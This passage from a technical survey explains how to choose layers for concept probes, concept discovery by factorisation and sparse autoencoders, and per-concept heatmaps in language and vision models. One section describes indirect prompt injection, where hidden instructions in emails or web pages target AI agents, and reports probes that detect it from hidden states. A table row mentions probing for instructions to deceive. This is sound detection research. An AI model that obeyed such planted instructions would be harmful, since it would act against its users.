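The researchers derived the 60% figure from the same models and tasks on which they tested it, so the rule may do worse on an unfamiliar model. Even in those tests, norm(x_mid) at 60% depth beat the last layer's output in only 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

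### Counting from the end

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, suggest that distance from the last layer is a more stable guide to the best layer than relative depth. They trained probes to predict whether a Qwen3 model's answer was wrong, using general knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The probes read activations either just before the model began its answer or near the end of it. The table gives the median best layer over the three sets of questions.

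| Time of reading | 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers | 8 billion, 36 layers | 32 billion, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 19 (68%, 9 from the end) | 25 (69%, 11 from the end) | 53 (83%, 11 from the end) |
| Near the end of the answer | 19 (68%, 9 from the end) | 25 (69%, 11 from the end) | 57 (89%, 7 from the end) |

The two smaller models fit either rule because they have similar numbers of layers. Only the 64-layer model is better described by counting from the end, and the results from truth probes contradict that rule. Qwen2.5 also has a 64-layer version, whose best layer for truth was 19 layers from the end. Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, this distance ranged from 8 to 19 layers and was much larger in the deep models than in the shallow ones. Relative depth is therefore the better guide for truth.

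The best layer also varied with the type of question. For general knowledge, the median best layer was 15 layers from the end. For medical questions, it was 9 layers from the end when probing before the answer and 3 when probing near the end of the answer. Some of this variation is probably noise. For example, the smallest model's best layer on medical questions means little because its linear probe had an AUROC of 0.514, barely above chance.

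### A concept without a typical depth

The results for prompt injection fit neither rule. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed eight models for whether the latest tool result contained such an attack. They read the activations just before the model began its response. The test data used attacks, agent instructions and task types that were absent from the training data.

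| Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% |

The best layer was later in the remaining four models. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, so weak probes cannot explain the differences in depth. The best depth also differed among the Qwen3.5 models, so knowing it for one would not have been enough to find it in another.

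The exact peaks are less certain than the table suggests. Dong and colleagues chose each layer by its score on the test data, and the concept was usually readable at several neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they used layer 25 for probes trained on English or Chinese alone, but layer 34 for a probe trained on both. On English test data, the English probe scored 0.975 and the joint probe 0.972. A small change in the training data can therefore move the peak by several layers with little effect on the score.

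The probes may also have measured different properties in different models. Dong and colleagues compared the probe scores with each model's own judgements about statements such as "prompt-injection risk is present". The scores tracked judgements about this general statement in some models and more specific cues in others, such as whether a tool result seemed to contain malicious instructions. If the same label corresponds to different properties in different models, there is little reason to expect the best layer to be at the same depth.

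### Image concepts in transformers

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how well concepts stand out at single image patches and text tokens. Their models included an image encoder, a text encoder and the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. On photographs with labelled materials, such as brick or carpet, they measured the share of patches showing a material that scored higher for that concept than 98% of patches from images without it. The average share rose with depth until the middle layers, where it levelled off and peaked at only about 40%.

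Most patches that show a material are hard to distinguish from other patches, even at a good layer. The highest-scoring patches are more reliable, so it matters how the analyst combines the scores. In Llama, Goldberg and colleagues detected objects in everyday photographs with an F1 score of 0.83 using only the highest-scoring patch in each image, and 0.67 averaging over all patches. F1 is high only if a detector finds most occurrences of a concept and raises few false alarms.

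The layer was chosen separately for each concept and each way of combining the scores. An analyst looking for the single strongest patch should do the same, since a layer that works well for averages may not be the best one for finding that patch.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the last layer is best in vision transformers. According to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Skean and colleagues found that it is, except in models that learn to predict an image piece by piece. Other researchers found that intermediate layers did better in models trained to match images with text, and also in standard vision transformers, particularly when the test images differed from the training images.

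The newer study, which covers 15 vision transformers and 18 image datasets, helps reconcile these results. The best location was most often in the final layer, but the best point within that layer was usually after the activation function in the feed-forward block, not at the layer's output. Probing at that point in the final layer beat probing the layer's output in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. Some of this advantage may come from the probe having more weights to fit, because the activations there generally have more dimensions than the residual stream.

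The gain from choosing the best location depended on the images. For the medium-sized DINOv2 model that the study compares across datasets, the best location improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings. Across all models, the gain was largest on the datasets where an ordinary probe made the most errors.

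A more controlled test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. The best layer was earlier when the changes were more severe. An analyst who expects unusual images should therefore also test layers well before the last one, even if the last layer is best on clean photographs.

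### Attribution in convolutional networks

For convolutional networks, *Visual-TCAV* compares layers by how much a concept contributes to the output, not by how easy the concept is to read. It starts with the CAV of a mean-difference probe and averages it over the spatial grid to get one weight per channel. It then sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest so that the largest is 1.

Next, it uses Integrated Gradients to divide the class output among the channels and positions of the layer. It keeps only the positive contributions and rescales them so that their total is at most 1. If R_pi is the contribution of channel i at position p, and v_i is the channel's weight, the concept's attribution is

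A = Σ_p m_p Σ_i v_i R_pi

where m_p lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the concept appears at position p. Suppose a layer has a single position with m = 1 and three channels that contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the output. If the concept's weights for these channels are 1, 0.5 and 0, its attribution is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

The researchers applied the method to the last seven layers of VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, averaging over 200 images per class. The final layer usually gave the highest attribution. For the class "golf ball", "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more at earlier layers, depending on the network. In a network that classified celebrities by gender, "lipstick" and "beard" already favoured one class over the other in the earlier layers tested. The researchers suggest that this may be because the task is easier.

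The maps of where each concept appears became coarser in later layers. The map for "pews" in a church, for example, was finer in the earlier layers, although the network did not recognise "car" well there. Vision transformers keep the same number of patches throughout, so their maps do not become coarser in the same way, although attention mixes information between patches. The *Visual-TCAV* experiments did not include vision transformers.

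To check the method, the researchers trained small networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In some versions of the training data, some or all of the images had a coloured square with a letter that identified the class. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong letter. A drop in accuracy showed that a network had relied on the letter, and the attributions mostly reflected this. TCAV scores were less informative because they stayed high for both the object and the letter in most networks.

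This check used only the last convolutional layer, so it can be used to compare concepts at that layer but not to compare layers. A concept's attribution at the last layer may also be high because of other features of the class. For example, photographs of striped fabric may activate a channel that responds to zebras in general. That channel would then get a large weight in the CAV for "striped", and the concept's attribution would include the effect of other zebra features. High attribution near the output is therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect the concept best there.

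### Why the last layers of classifiers and language models differ

A network's last activation has to suit the linear map that turns it into outputs. In an image classifier, this map gives each class one score for the whole image, so training pushes the last layers to separate the classes, along with concepts associated with them, such as "striped" when one of the classes is "zebra".

At each position in a text, a language model's final map scores every possible next token. If a statement is nearly always followed by a line break, the last layer can give the line break a high score whether or not the statement is true, and training does not push it to represent true and false statements differently. Topic, tone and truth may help the model predict later words, but the last layer at a given token has to represent them only as far as they affect the next token. A probe for such a property is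 likely to work better in earlier layers, before the model has determined its next-token prediction.

An experiment in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* supports the idea that the training task determines what the last layers specialise in. When the researchers probed a pretrained vision model on images very different from its training data, intermediate layers did best. After they trained the model further on the new images, probe accuracy increased with depth up to the final layers. The architecture stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change.

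The training task is not the whole explanation, though. Probing at a better location helped vision transformers trained as classifiers more than other kinds of vision transformer, removing 15.7% of their errors on average, compared with 7.6% for DINOv3, which learns without labels. The gains were smaller in model families that had processed more training data, perhaps because those models saw more images like the test images. But the families differ in other ways too, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

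### Choosing which layers to try first

Five depths make a reasonable first test for a language model. When they did not sweep every layer, Wu and Wei mostly tried layers at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the model's depth. In a 64-layer model, these are roughly layers 26, 38, 45, 51 and 64. These depths would have come close to the best layer for truth in every Qwen2.5 model but missed the early peaks for prompt injection, so adding two layers from the first third is worthwhile for an unfamiliar concept. Such a test does not need many labels. With 256 training examples, a probe for prompt injection in Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the unseen attacks and tasks.

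Reading all layers at once avoids having to choose one but can require far more labels. Wu and Wei also tested a probe that read every layer at every token. When probing for truth, it needed at least about 10,000 labels to outperform the single-layer probe in the three largest Qwen2.5 models, and about 32,000 in the four smaller ones.

An analyst who takes a depth from a published study should check how layers are counted in that study. The numbering starts at zero in some studies and at one in others, and sometimes includes the token embeddings as a layer. In a 24-layer model, a difference of one layer is about 4% of the depth.

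The ranges below are starting points for a layer sweep. Most come from a few models, and the evidence for convolutional networks is partly about attribution, so an analyst should extend the sweep if the best layer falls at the edge of a range.

| Architecture and concept | Where to start | Source | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: truth of a short statement | 64–80% | Wu and Wei | One model family; last token only |
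| Language model: category of a text | 50–70%, after the second normalisation step | *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* | Averages over tokens; less benefit from the layer output |
| Language model: instruction to deceive | 34–63% | Bajwa and Poesio | One model |
| Language model: whether its answer is wrong | 58–89% | Mrykhin and Malykh | Later for medical questions and in the 64-layer model |
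| Language model: prompt injection | All depths | Dong and colleagues | Best layer as early as 6% |
| Transformers for images or text: concept at a single patch or token | Middle layers onwards | Goldberg and colleagues | Best layer chosen separately for each concept |
| Vision transformer: category of an image | Final layer, inside the feed-forward part | *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* | Earlier for drawings and distorted photographs |
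| Vision transformer: typical colour of an object | Middle layers onwards | Chen and colleagues | Harder to read in the final layers of three of the five encoders |
| Convolutional classifier: objects and their typical parts | Last convolutional layers | Konz and colleagues; *Visual-TCAV* | Earlier for some parts, such as the dimples of a golf ball, and for finer maps |
| Convolutional classifier: shape | Last convolutional layer, before pooling | Hermann and colleagues | Harder to read after pooling or in fully connected layers |
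| Convolutional classifier: colour | Any layer | Kim and colleagues | Also readable in untrained networks |

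## Where to split the network when concepts are discovered rather than labelled

A layer sweep needs labelled examples. An analyst who doesn't know which concepts to look for can instead run an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in the activations, then name the patterns by looking at examples. Without labels, there is no accuracy curve to compare across layers, so the analyst judges each layer by how well its patterns reconstruct the activations, recur on new data, account for the output and make sense to people. The layer that does best on one of these criteria may do badly on another.

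### Discovery as factorisation

Most discovery methods solve the same problem under different constraints, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Let A be a matrix with one row for each input, containing that input's activation at the chosen layer. The method looks for two smaller matrices with

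A ≈ UVᵀ

Each of the k columns of V is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. The k coefficients in each row of U give the amount of each concept in one input. The method chooses U and V to minimize the squared difference between A and UVᵀ.

| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each input contains exactly one concept |
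| Principal components | The columns of V are perpendicular | Lowest possible error, but coefficients can be negative |
| Non-negative factorisation | U and V contain no negative numbers | Concepts can only add to an activation, never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained encoder computes U, with few non-zero numbers per row | V can have more directions than the activation has dimensions |

Suppose a layer has three channels, and four image crops have these activations:

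| Crop | Activation | Coefficient of "stripes" | Coefficient of "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 1 |

Non-negative factorisation with k = 2 finds the directions (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 2) for grass. Crop 4, for example, is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2). This is the only exact non-negative solution, apart from the order and scale of the directions.

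Two principal components, computed without subtracting the average, also reproduce the crops exactly. But the first, (0.69, 0.57, 0.44), mixes both concepts, and the second, (0.59, −0.10, −0.80), contrasts them. k-means puts crop 4 in its own cluster and groups the other three around (1.33, 1.33, 1.33), which matches neither stripes nor grass.

The usual algorithm for non-negative factorisation starts from a guess, then alternates between finding the best U for the current V and the best V for that U. This can end in a solution that is only locally optimal, so different starting points may give different concepts. For a new image, the analyst keeps V fixed and solves for the coefficients.

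The example works because crops 1 and 2 each show one concept alone. If the data contained only crops 3 and 4, the directions (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2) would fit just as well. Factorisation therefore cannot reliably separate concepts that always occur together.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the methods at the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. To measure stability, they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the data and matched the resulting concepts.

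| | Principal components | Non-negative factorisation | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0% | 44% | 95% |
| Difference between subsets (lower is more stable) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Non-negative factorisation was chosen as a compromise because its error is close to the lowest possible and its concepts are much more stable than principal components.

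### The case for the penultimate layer

Earlier discovery methods generally used a deep layer without justifying the choice. To test that choice, Fel, Boutin and colleagues repeated their comparison on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet-50, and the last block generally gave the best results.

They also tested how well the concepts' importance scores matched their effects on the output. Concept deletion sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and measures the area under the output curve as the output falls. A smaller area is better. Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and adds the concepts back, so a larger area is better. Concept fidelity removes random groups of concepts and computes the correlation between each group's total importance and the drop in output. All three measures, averaged over eight ways of scoring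 importance, improved at layers closer to the output.

A theorem explains why scores can be so accurate at the penultimate layer. The class output there is a weighted sum of the activation, y = a · w + b. If the reconstruction of a is the sum of the concept directions vᵢ multiplied by their coefficients uᵢ, then

y = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k, with cᵢ = uᵢ (vᵢ · w)

Removing concept i lowers the output by exactly cᵢ, whichever other concepts are present. Ranking concepts by cᵢ therefore gives the best possible deletion and insertion curves. Removing a group of concepts lowers the output by the sum of their cᵢ, so the fidelity correlation is 1.

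Four methods are optimal for this reason. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion (which removes one concept at a time) and RISE all rank concepts by cᵢ. RISE averages the output over random masks, which gives half of cᵢ plus a constant and so preserves the ranking. The plain gradient gives only vᵢ · w, so it ignores how much of the concept an image contains.

This proof uses only the linearity of the last step, so it works for any directions, even random ones. In the example, let w = (1, 1, 0) and b = 0, so crop 4 has an output of 7. With the non-negative directions, stripes contribute 6 and grass contributes 1. With the principal components, the two contributions are 6.78 and 0.22. Both sets of scores are optimal by the theorem, but only the first set describes concepts an analyst would want. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust the importance scores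 at the penultimate layer, but not to look for concepts there.

Additive scores fail when the later computation is nonlinear. If that computation were max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 5), the output for crop 4 would be 2. Removing stripes would lower it by 2, removing grass by 1, and removing both by 2, so adding one fixed score per concept could not predict all three results. Part of the improvement across ResNet-50's blocks may therefore come from having less nonlinear computation left rather than from better concepts.

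The scores also describe the reconstruction, and the network's output for it may differ from its output for the original activation. This difference is worth checking when the relative error is 0.57. The linearity that makes the scores exact also limits the TCAV score at this layer to 0 or 1.

The average pooling just before ResNet-50's penultimate layer is linear too, so the analyst can factorise the activations at the 49 grid positions before pooling without losing the guarantee. Each concept's contribution is then a sum over positions, and the terms of that sum show roughly where in the image the contribution comes from.

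### When one layer merges several concepts

In their work on CRAFT, Fel and colleagues argue that as a classifier brings the activations of each class closer together, distinct concepts merge, at different layers for different concepts. A single deep split can then produce a "concept" whose example crops seem to have little in common. Their remedy is to factorise again at an earlier layer, but only for the concepts that are unclear:

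1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut them into random crops.
2. Compute the crops' activations at a deep layer, average them over the grid and factorise them.
3. Look at the crops with the highest coefficients for each concept. If a concept is hard to understand, keep the 10% of crops that contain most of it.
4. Compute the activations of these crops at an earlier layer and factorise those. The new directions are sub-concepts.
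5. Repeat this for any sub-concept that is still unclear.

The data shrink quickly. From 5,000 crops, the second factorisation would use 500 and the third only 50.

Fel and colleagues tested whether people found the sub-concepts more coherent than the original concepts. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Among 37 people without expertise, accuracy was 61.1% for the original concepts and 67.0% for the sub-concepts. Among 36 machine learning experts, the figures were 70.2% and 74.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept and chose the group it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

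The second result is less impressive than it seems, because a smaller group of similar crops will usually look like a better fit. Neither test included sub-concepts from a second factorisation at the same layer, so the experiments support splitting unclear concepts but don't show how much of the benefit comes from moving to an earlier layer.

Earlier layers also give finer maps. In ResNet-50, adjacent grid positions are 8 pixels apart in layers with a 28 × 28 grid, compared with 32 pixels in the last convolutional layer.

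A disadvantage of earlier layers is that their gradients are noisier, so CRAFT measures importance by the Sobol index instead. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1 and calculates how much of the output's variance would remain if all concepts except one were fixed. For crop 4 with the linear output, the contributions of 6 and 1 give indices of 36/37 and 1/37, or 0.97 and 0.03. Ranking by this index gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking by TCAV scores. But the index ignores sign, so a concept that lowers the output by 6 ranks as high as one that raises it by 6. *FACE* (2025) builds on both CRAFT's factorisation and its Sobol index.

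### How stable concept directions are at different depths

An analyst who has discovered a concept at one layer can use its example crops as labelled data to train CAVs at other layers. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured how reproducible CAVs are at seven layers in each of three image classifiers and ten layers in each of three object detectors.

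For each concept and layer, they trained 15 CAVs from different starting conditions. They measured separability as the average F1 score for telling the concept from the other concepts, consistency as the average cosine similarity between the 15 CAVs, and stability as the product of the two. They compared CAVs trained on activations averaged over the grid with ones that had a separate weight for every grid position.

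| Network | Layers tested | Most stable layer, averaged | Most stable layer, full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 | 5 (0.900) | 4 (0.689) |
| SqueezeNet | 7 | 7 (0.876) | 6 (0.752) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7 | 6 (0.885) | 6 (0.816) |
| YOLOv5 (detector) | 10 | 6 (0.915) | 8 (0.626) |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 10 | 9 (0.882) | 10 (0.647) |
| SSD (detector) | 10 | 6 (0.909) | 10 (0.712) |

With averaged activations, the last tested layer was best only in SqueezeNet. A middle layer can be best because separability can rise with depth while consistency falls. In ResNet-50, separability rose from 0.668 at the first tested layer to 0.960 at the last, but consistency fell from 0.969 to 0.869. Averaging raised the best score in every network, probably because it reduces overfitting to the 80 training examples.

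These results come from three concepts per network and 20 validation images per concept, so small differences between layers mean little. Mikriukov and colleagues had discovered the detectors' concepts, "legs", "head" and "torso", by factorising three layers of YOLOv5. YOLOv5 then scored highest at one of those layers, so that peak may partly reflect how they chose the concepts.

In the same study, Mikriukov and colleagues tested the effect of gradient noise by comparing concept attributions from ordinary gradients with those from gradients averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. For averaged CAVs in ResNet-50, the two differed by 20.7% at the first layer tested and by 0.6% at the last. Their signs still agreed in at least 90% of cases at every layer of ResNet-50 and YOLOv5. Noise therefore doesn't rule out an early layer, though it is a reason to smooth the gradients there.

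### Choosing a layer for a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models at a single layer chosen in advance. *Chessformer* (2026) describes choosing a middle layer as common practice, because middle layers often contain the most interpretable representations. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer three quarters of the way through the model as the standard choice.

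An SAE dictionary from the first layer is a poor guide to the rest of the model, while neighbouring layers further on have more in common. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared features (the directions in an SAE's dictionary) across layers of the small language model GPT2-Small. It found that 86.8% of first-layer features had no close match in the second layer, while only 16.0% of second-layer features had no close match in the third. The first layer also held 91% of the features that respond to only one word and its variants, although these made up only 1.35% of the features there. The effect of deleting a feature depended partly on how the SAE had been trained, so comparisons between layers should use the same training method.

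Reconstruction error alone can point to the wrong layer. *Less is Enough* (2026) compares SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Layer 8 was the hardest to reconstruct, and layer 16 outperformed layer 24 on downstream tasks, including by 3.46% in toxicity detection. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that deeper layers of the vision transformer DINOv3 were harder to reconstruct but gave features that matched labelled concepts better, so minimising reconstruction error would have led to choosing too early a layer.

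Methods applied to the same model can also trade off reconstruction against interpretability. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compares ways of describing the activations of a transformer trained on disease histories. Simple rules were somewhat better at predicting when one of the transformer's own activation coordinates was high than when an SAE feature was active (0.751 against 0.699). But these thresholded coordinates left 80.9% of the variance unexplained, while the SAE left 0.2%.

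Stability needs a separate check, because training the same SAE with a different random seed can give different features. In one comparison in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of features that recurred between seeds ranged from about 6% to more than 70% across models and layers.

Zeng and colleagues choose a layer for each token instead of using a fixed one. They score each layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability and summing over the activation's dimensions. They select the highest-scoring layer from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and train one SAE on all the selected activations. Before selecting, they standardise each token's scores across layers, but this doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a bias towards layers with large gradients.

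Zeng and colleagues' SAE had 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for a similar SAE fixed at layer 11. A language model also rated the features of their SAE as slightly clearer (4.44 against 4.15 out of 5). However, their SAE had a higher reconstruction error (0.24 against 0.13). When they put the reconstructions into the model they were studying in place of its original activations, it predicted text better. They see this as an advantage, but it also means the reconstruction changes what the model does, which is a drawback for anyone trying to explain the original model.

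Choosing a layer for each token may add less variety than it seems to. In one sample, 87 of 100 features activated at only one layer.

### Dictionaries trained across layers

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. With xₗ as the activation at layer l, it computes one shared set of coefficients z and reconstructs every layer from it:

z = sparsify(Σₗ Eₗᵀxₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

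Eₗ and Dₗ are the encoder and decoder for layer l, and "sparsify" keeps only the largest positive values. A feature that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. Barez and colleagues explain that this makes the feature easier to follow through the model. This version is called acausal because it reconstructs the layers it reads. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes it from causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones.

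In practice, ordinary crosscoder features depend on few layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. They set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured the relative change in a feature's coefficient. They then divided the sum of these changes by the largest one to estimate how many layers the feature relies on. For example, changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with no change for the other four layers, would give 1.6/0.8 = 2. The average was about 2 in the model whose distribution they report, although the decoder weights were spread almost evenly over all eight layers.

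The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for single features on six text classification tasks.

| Model | Single-layer SAEs | Crosscoder | Modified crosscoder | Modified, with layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The modified crosscoder builds the weights for all layers from a small set of shared components. One version also uses layer masking, which hides each layer with 5% probability during training so that features cannot rely on just one. Only the version with masking made features depend on more layers, roughly doubling the average number, but the version without masking classified better. The improvement over single-layer SAEs therefore doesn't seem to come from using more layers. Each result is from one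 training run, so smaller differences may not replicate.

A crosscoder, like a probe on joined activations, does not provide a split point. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes an alternative for image networks that avoids this problem by building a separate dictionary at each layer, with eight concepts per channel, and linking concepts from different layers in a graph.

### A procedure for choosing the split

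For a first attempt, three depths are usually enough to see whether the choice matters. In ResNet-50, these could be the stages with grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. In a language model, they could be a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The analyst should use the same inputs and number of concepts at each depth, then compare four things:

1. **Reconstruction.** Measure the relative error on new inputs, then pass the reconstructions through the rest of the network. For a language model, the recovered share is 1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss). If these losses are 3.5, 3.0 and 13.0, the share is 0.95.
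2. **Stability.** Factorise two halves of the data separately, pair up the most similar concepts and average their cosine similarities. Non-negative directions can look similar by chance, so repeat this after shuffling each channel's values among the inputs to get a baseline.
3. **Faithfulness.** Delete concepts in order of importance and compare the curve with deletion in random order at the same layer. A perfect fidelity correlation at the penultimate layer is not evidence for the concepts, because linearity guarantees it.
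4. **Recognisability.** Ask people who don't know which layer the crops or text excerpts come from to find the odd one out among five.

It is better not to average these results into one score, because the concepts found at a layer may be easy to recognise but leave out most of what the network uses. The analyst can first rule out any layer where the reconstruction changes the output substantially or the concepts are no more stable than the shuffled baseline. Of the remaining layers, the one with the most recognisable concepts is a sensible choice for explaining decisions to people, and the most faithful one for measuring contributions to the output.

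If only one or two concepts at that depth are unclear, the analyst can keep the others there. For each unclear concept, the analyst takes the 10% of inputs with the highest coefficients and factorises them twice, at the original depth and at the next earlier one. If people recognise the sub-concepts from the earlier depth more often, and these are also stable, the original layer had probably merged them. If both sets are equally clear, the concept only needed a finer division, and the analyst can keep the original split point.

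## Computing a separate heatmap for each concept

Attribution in two steps can recover the table of joint contributions that an ordinary heatmap adds up. The first step divides the output y among the concepts at the split point, giving each concept a relevance R_k. The second step divides each R_k among the pixels as if it were the network's output, giving R_pk. The values of R_pk for one concept form its heatmap.

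LRP and gradient × input both work backwards from the output. To compute the heatmap for one concept, the analyst runs the backward pass as far as the split point, sets the relevance of all other concepts to zero and continues to the pixels. Each concept needs its own backward pass, so K heatmaps take about K times as long as one. Chormai and colleagues therefore recommend considering speed when choosing the attribution method.

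Suppose an image has two pixels and the split point has two channels. Pixel 1 adds (3, 1) to the activation and pixel 2 adds (1, 2), so the activation is a = (4, 3). The class output is y = 2a₁ = 8. Gradient × input gives pixel 1 a relevance of 6 and pixel 2 a relevance of 2.

If each channel stands for one concept, channel 1 receives all 8 units, and its heatmap is the same as the ordinary one. Channel 2 receives none, although pixel 2 activates channel 2 more strongly than it activates channel 1. A concept heatmap can therefore differ greatly from a map of where the concept is active.

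### Passing relevance through chosen channels

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, adds a switch to the ordinary LRP rule. If z_ij is what neuron i contributed to the sum z_j of a neuron j in the next layer, then j passes back to i

(z_ij / z_j) · s_j · R_j

where s_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it does not. In layers where the analyst has chosen no channel, every switch is 1. Adding up the resulting heatmap over all pixels gives the channel's total contribution, and adding it up over one region gives its contribution there.

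The analyst can also set switches in two layers at once to see how much a simple concept contributes through a more complex one. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, VGG16 used a channel that responds to animals on branches. Much of this channel's relevance came from earlier channels that respond to horizontal pieces of wood and to colourful feathers.

Analysts usually interpret a channel by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the most relevance, which can give a different impression. For several channels involved in recognising the watermarked safe, the most activating images suggested white strokes of any kind, while the most relevant ones showed that the network mainly used the channels for written characters.

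Separate heatmaps can also show opposing contributions from the same pixels. Achtibat and colleagues examined four VGG16 channels that responded to buttons and keys. In a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. In a photograph of a laptop, the signs were reversed. The channels' activation maps looked alike and did not show this difference.

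The method is simplest to use when each channel stands for one concept, but often it doesn't. One of the watermark channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can also be spread over many channels. Their method can switch on several channels together, but a group of whole channels still cannot isolate a direction that runs diagonally between them.

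### From channels to directions

Chormai and colleagues allow a concept to be any direction in activation space, or a subspace spanned by several directions. They insert a virtual layer at the split point that rotates the activation into new coordinates and then back again. Let U be a D × D matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, where D is the number of channels. The columns form K blocks, U_1 to U_K, one for each concept. The coordinates of concept k are h_k = U_kᵀa, and the layer outputs

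a′ = U_1h_1 + U_2h_2 + … + U_Kh_K = UUᵀa = a

Because a′ equals a, the virtual layer does not change the network's output. But relevance propagated backward now passes through the concept coordinates, where the analyst can separate it by concept.

Suppose LRP has assigned relevance R_j to channel j. Concept k supplied the part (U_kh_k)_j of the activation a_j, so it receives the same share of R_j. Writing c_j for R_j / a_j and adding up over the channels gives

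R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc)

The context vector c describes how the output responds to each channel, with c_j = 0 where a_j = 0. For gradient × input, c is the gradient. For Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, c is the average gradient along the path. In a convolutional network, the analyst applies the same U at every grid position and adds up the results.

The concepts' relevances add up to the total relevance at the layer:

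R_1 + … + R_K = aᵀ(U_1U_1ᵀ + … + U_KU_Kᵀ)c = aᵀUUᵀc = aᵀc = Σ_j R_j

The proof works only if UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so the directions must be perpendicular and span the whole space. CAVs for labelled concepts are rarely perpendicular. In the two-pixel example, a = (4, 3) and c = (2, 0). If the CAVs are u_1 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the products (u_k · a)(u_k · c) are 8 and 5.76. They add up to 13.76, but the output is 8.

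For such cases, Chormai and colleagues replace the second factor. They form a matrix with the CAVs as columns, compute its pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse that also exists for non-square matrices) and multiply c by the concept's row. The rows here are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), so the relevances are 4 × 2 = 8 and 4.8 × 0 = 0. If the CAVs do not span the space, a remainder term accounts for what they leave out.

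### The most relevant direction

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction u of length 1 with the highest average relevance over a set of images. Twice this average equals uᵀΣu, where

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

and E is the average over the images. Since Σ is symmetric, uᵀΣu is largest when u is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The average relevance of that direction is half the eigenvalue. To get a subspace of d dimensions, the analyst takes the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If c were equal to a, PRCA would find the ordinary principal components, computed without subtracting the average.

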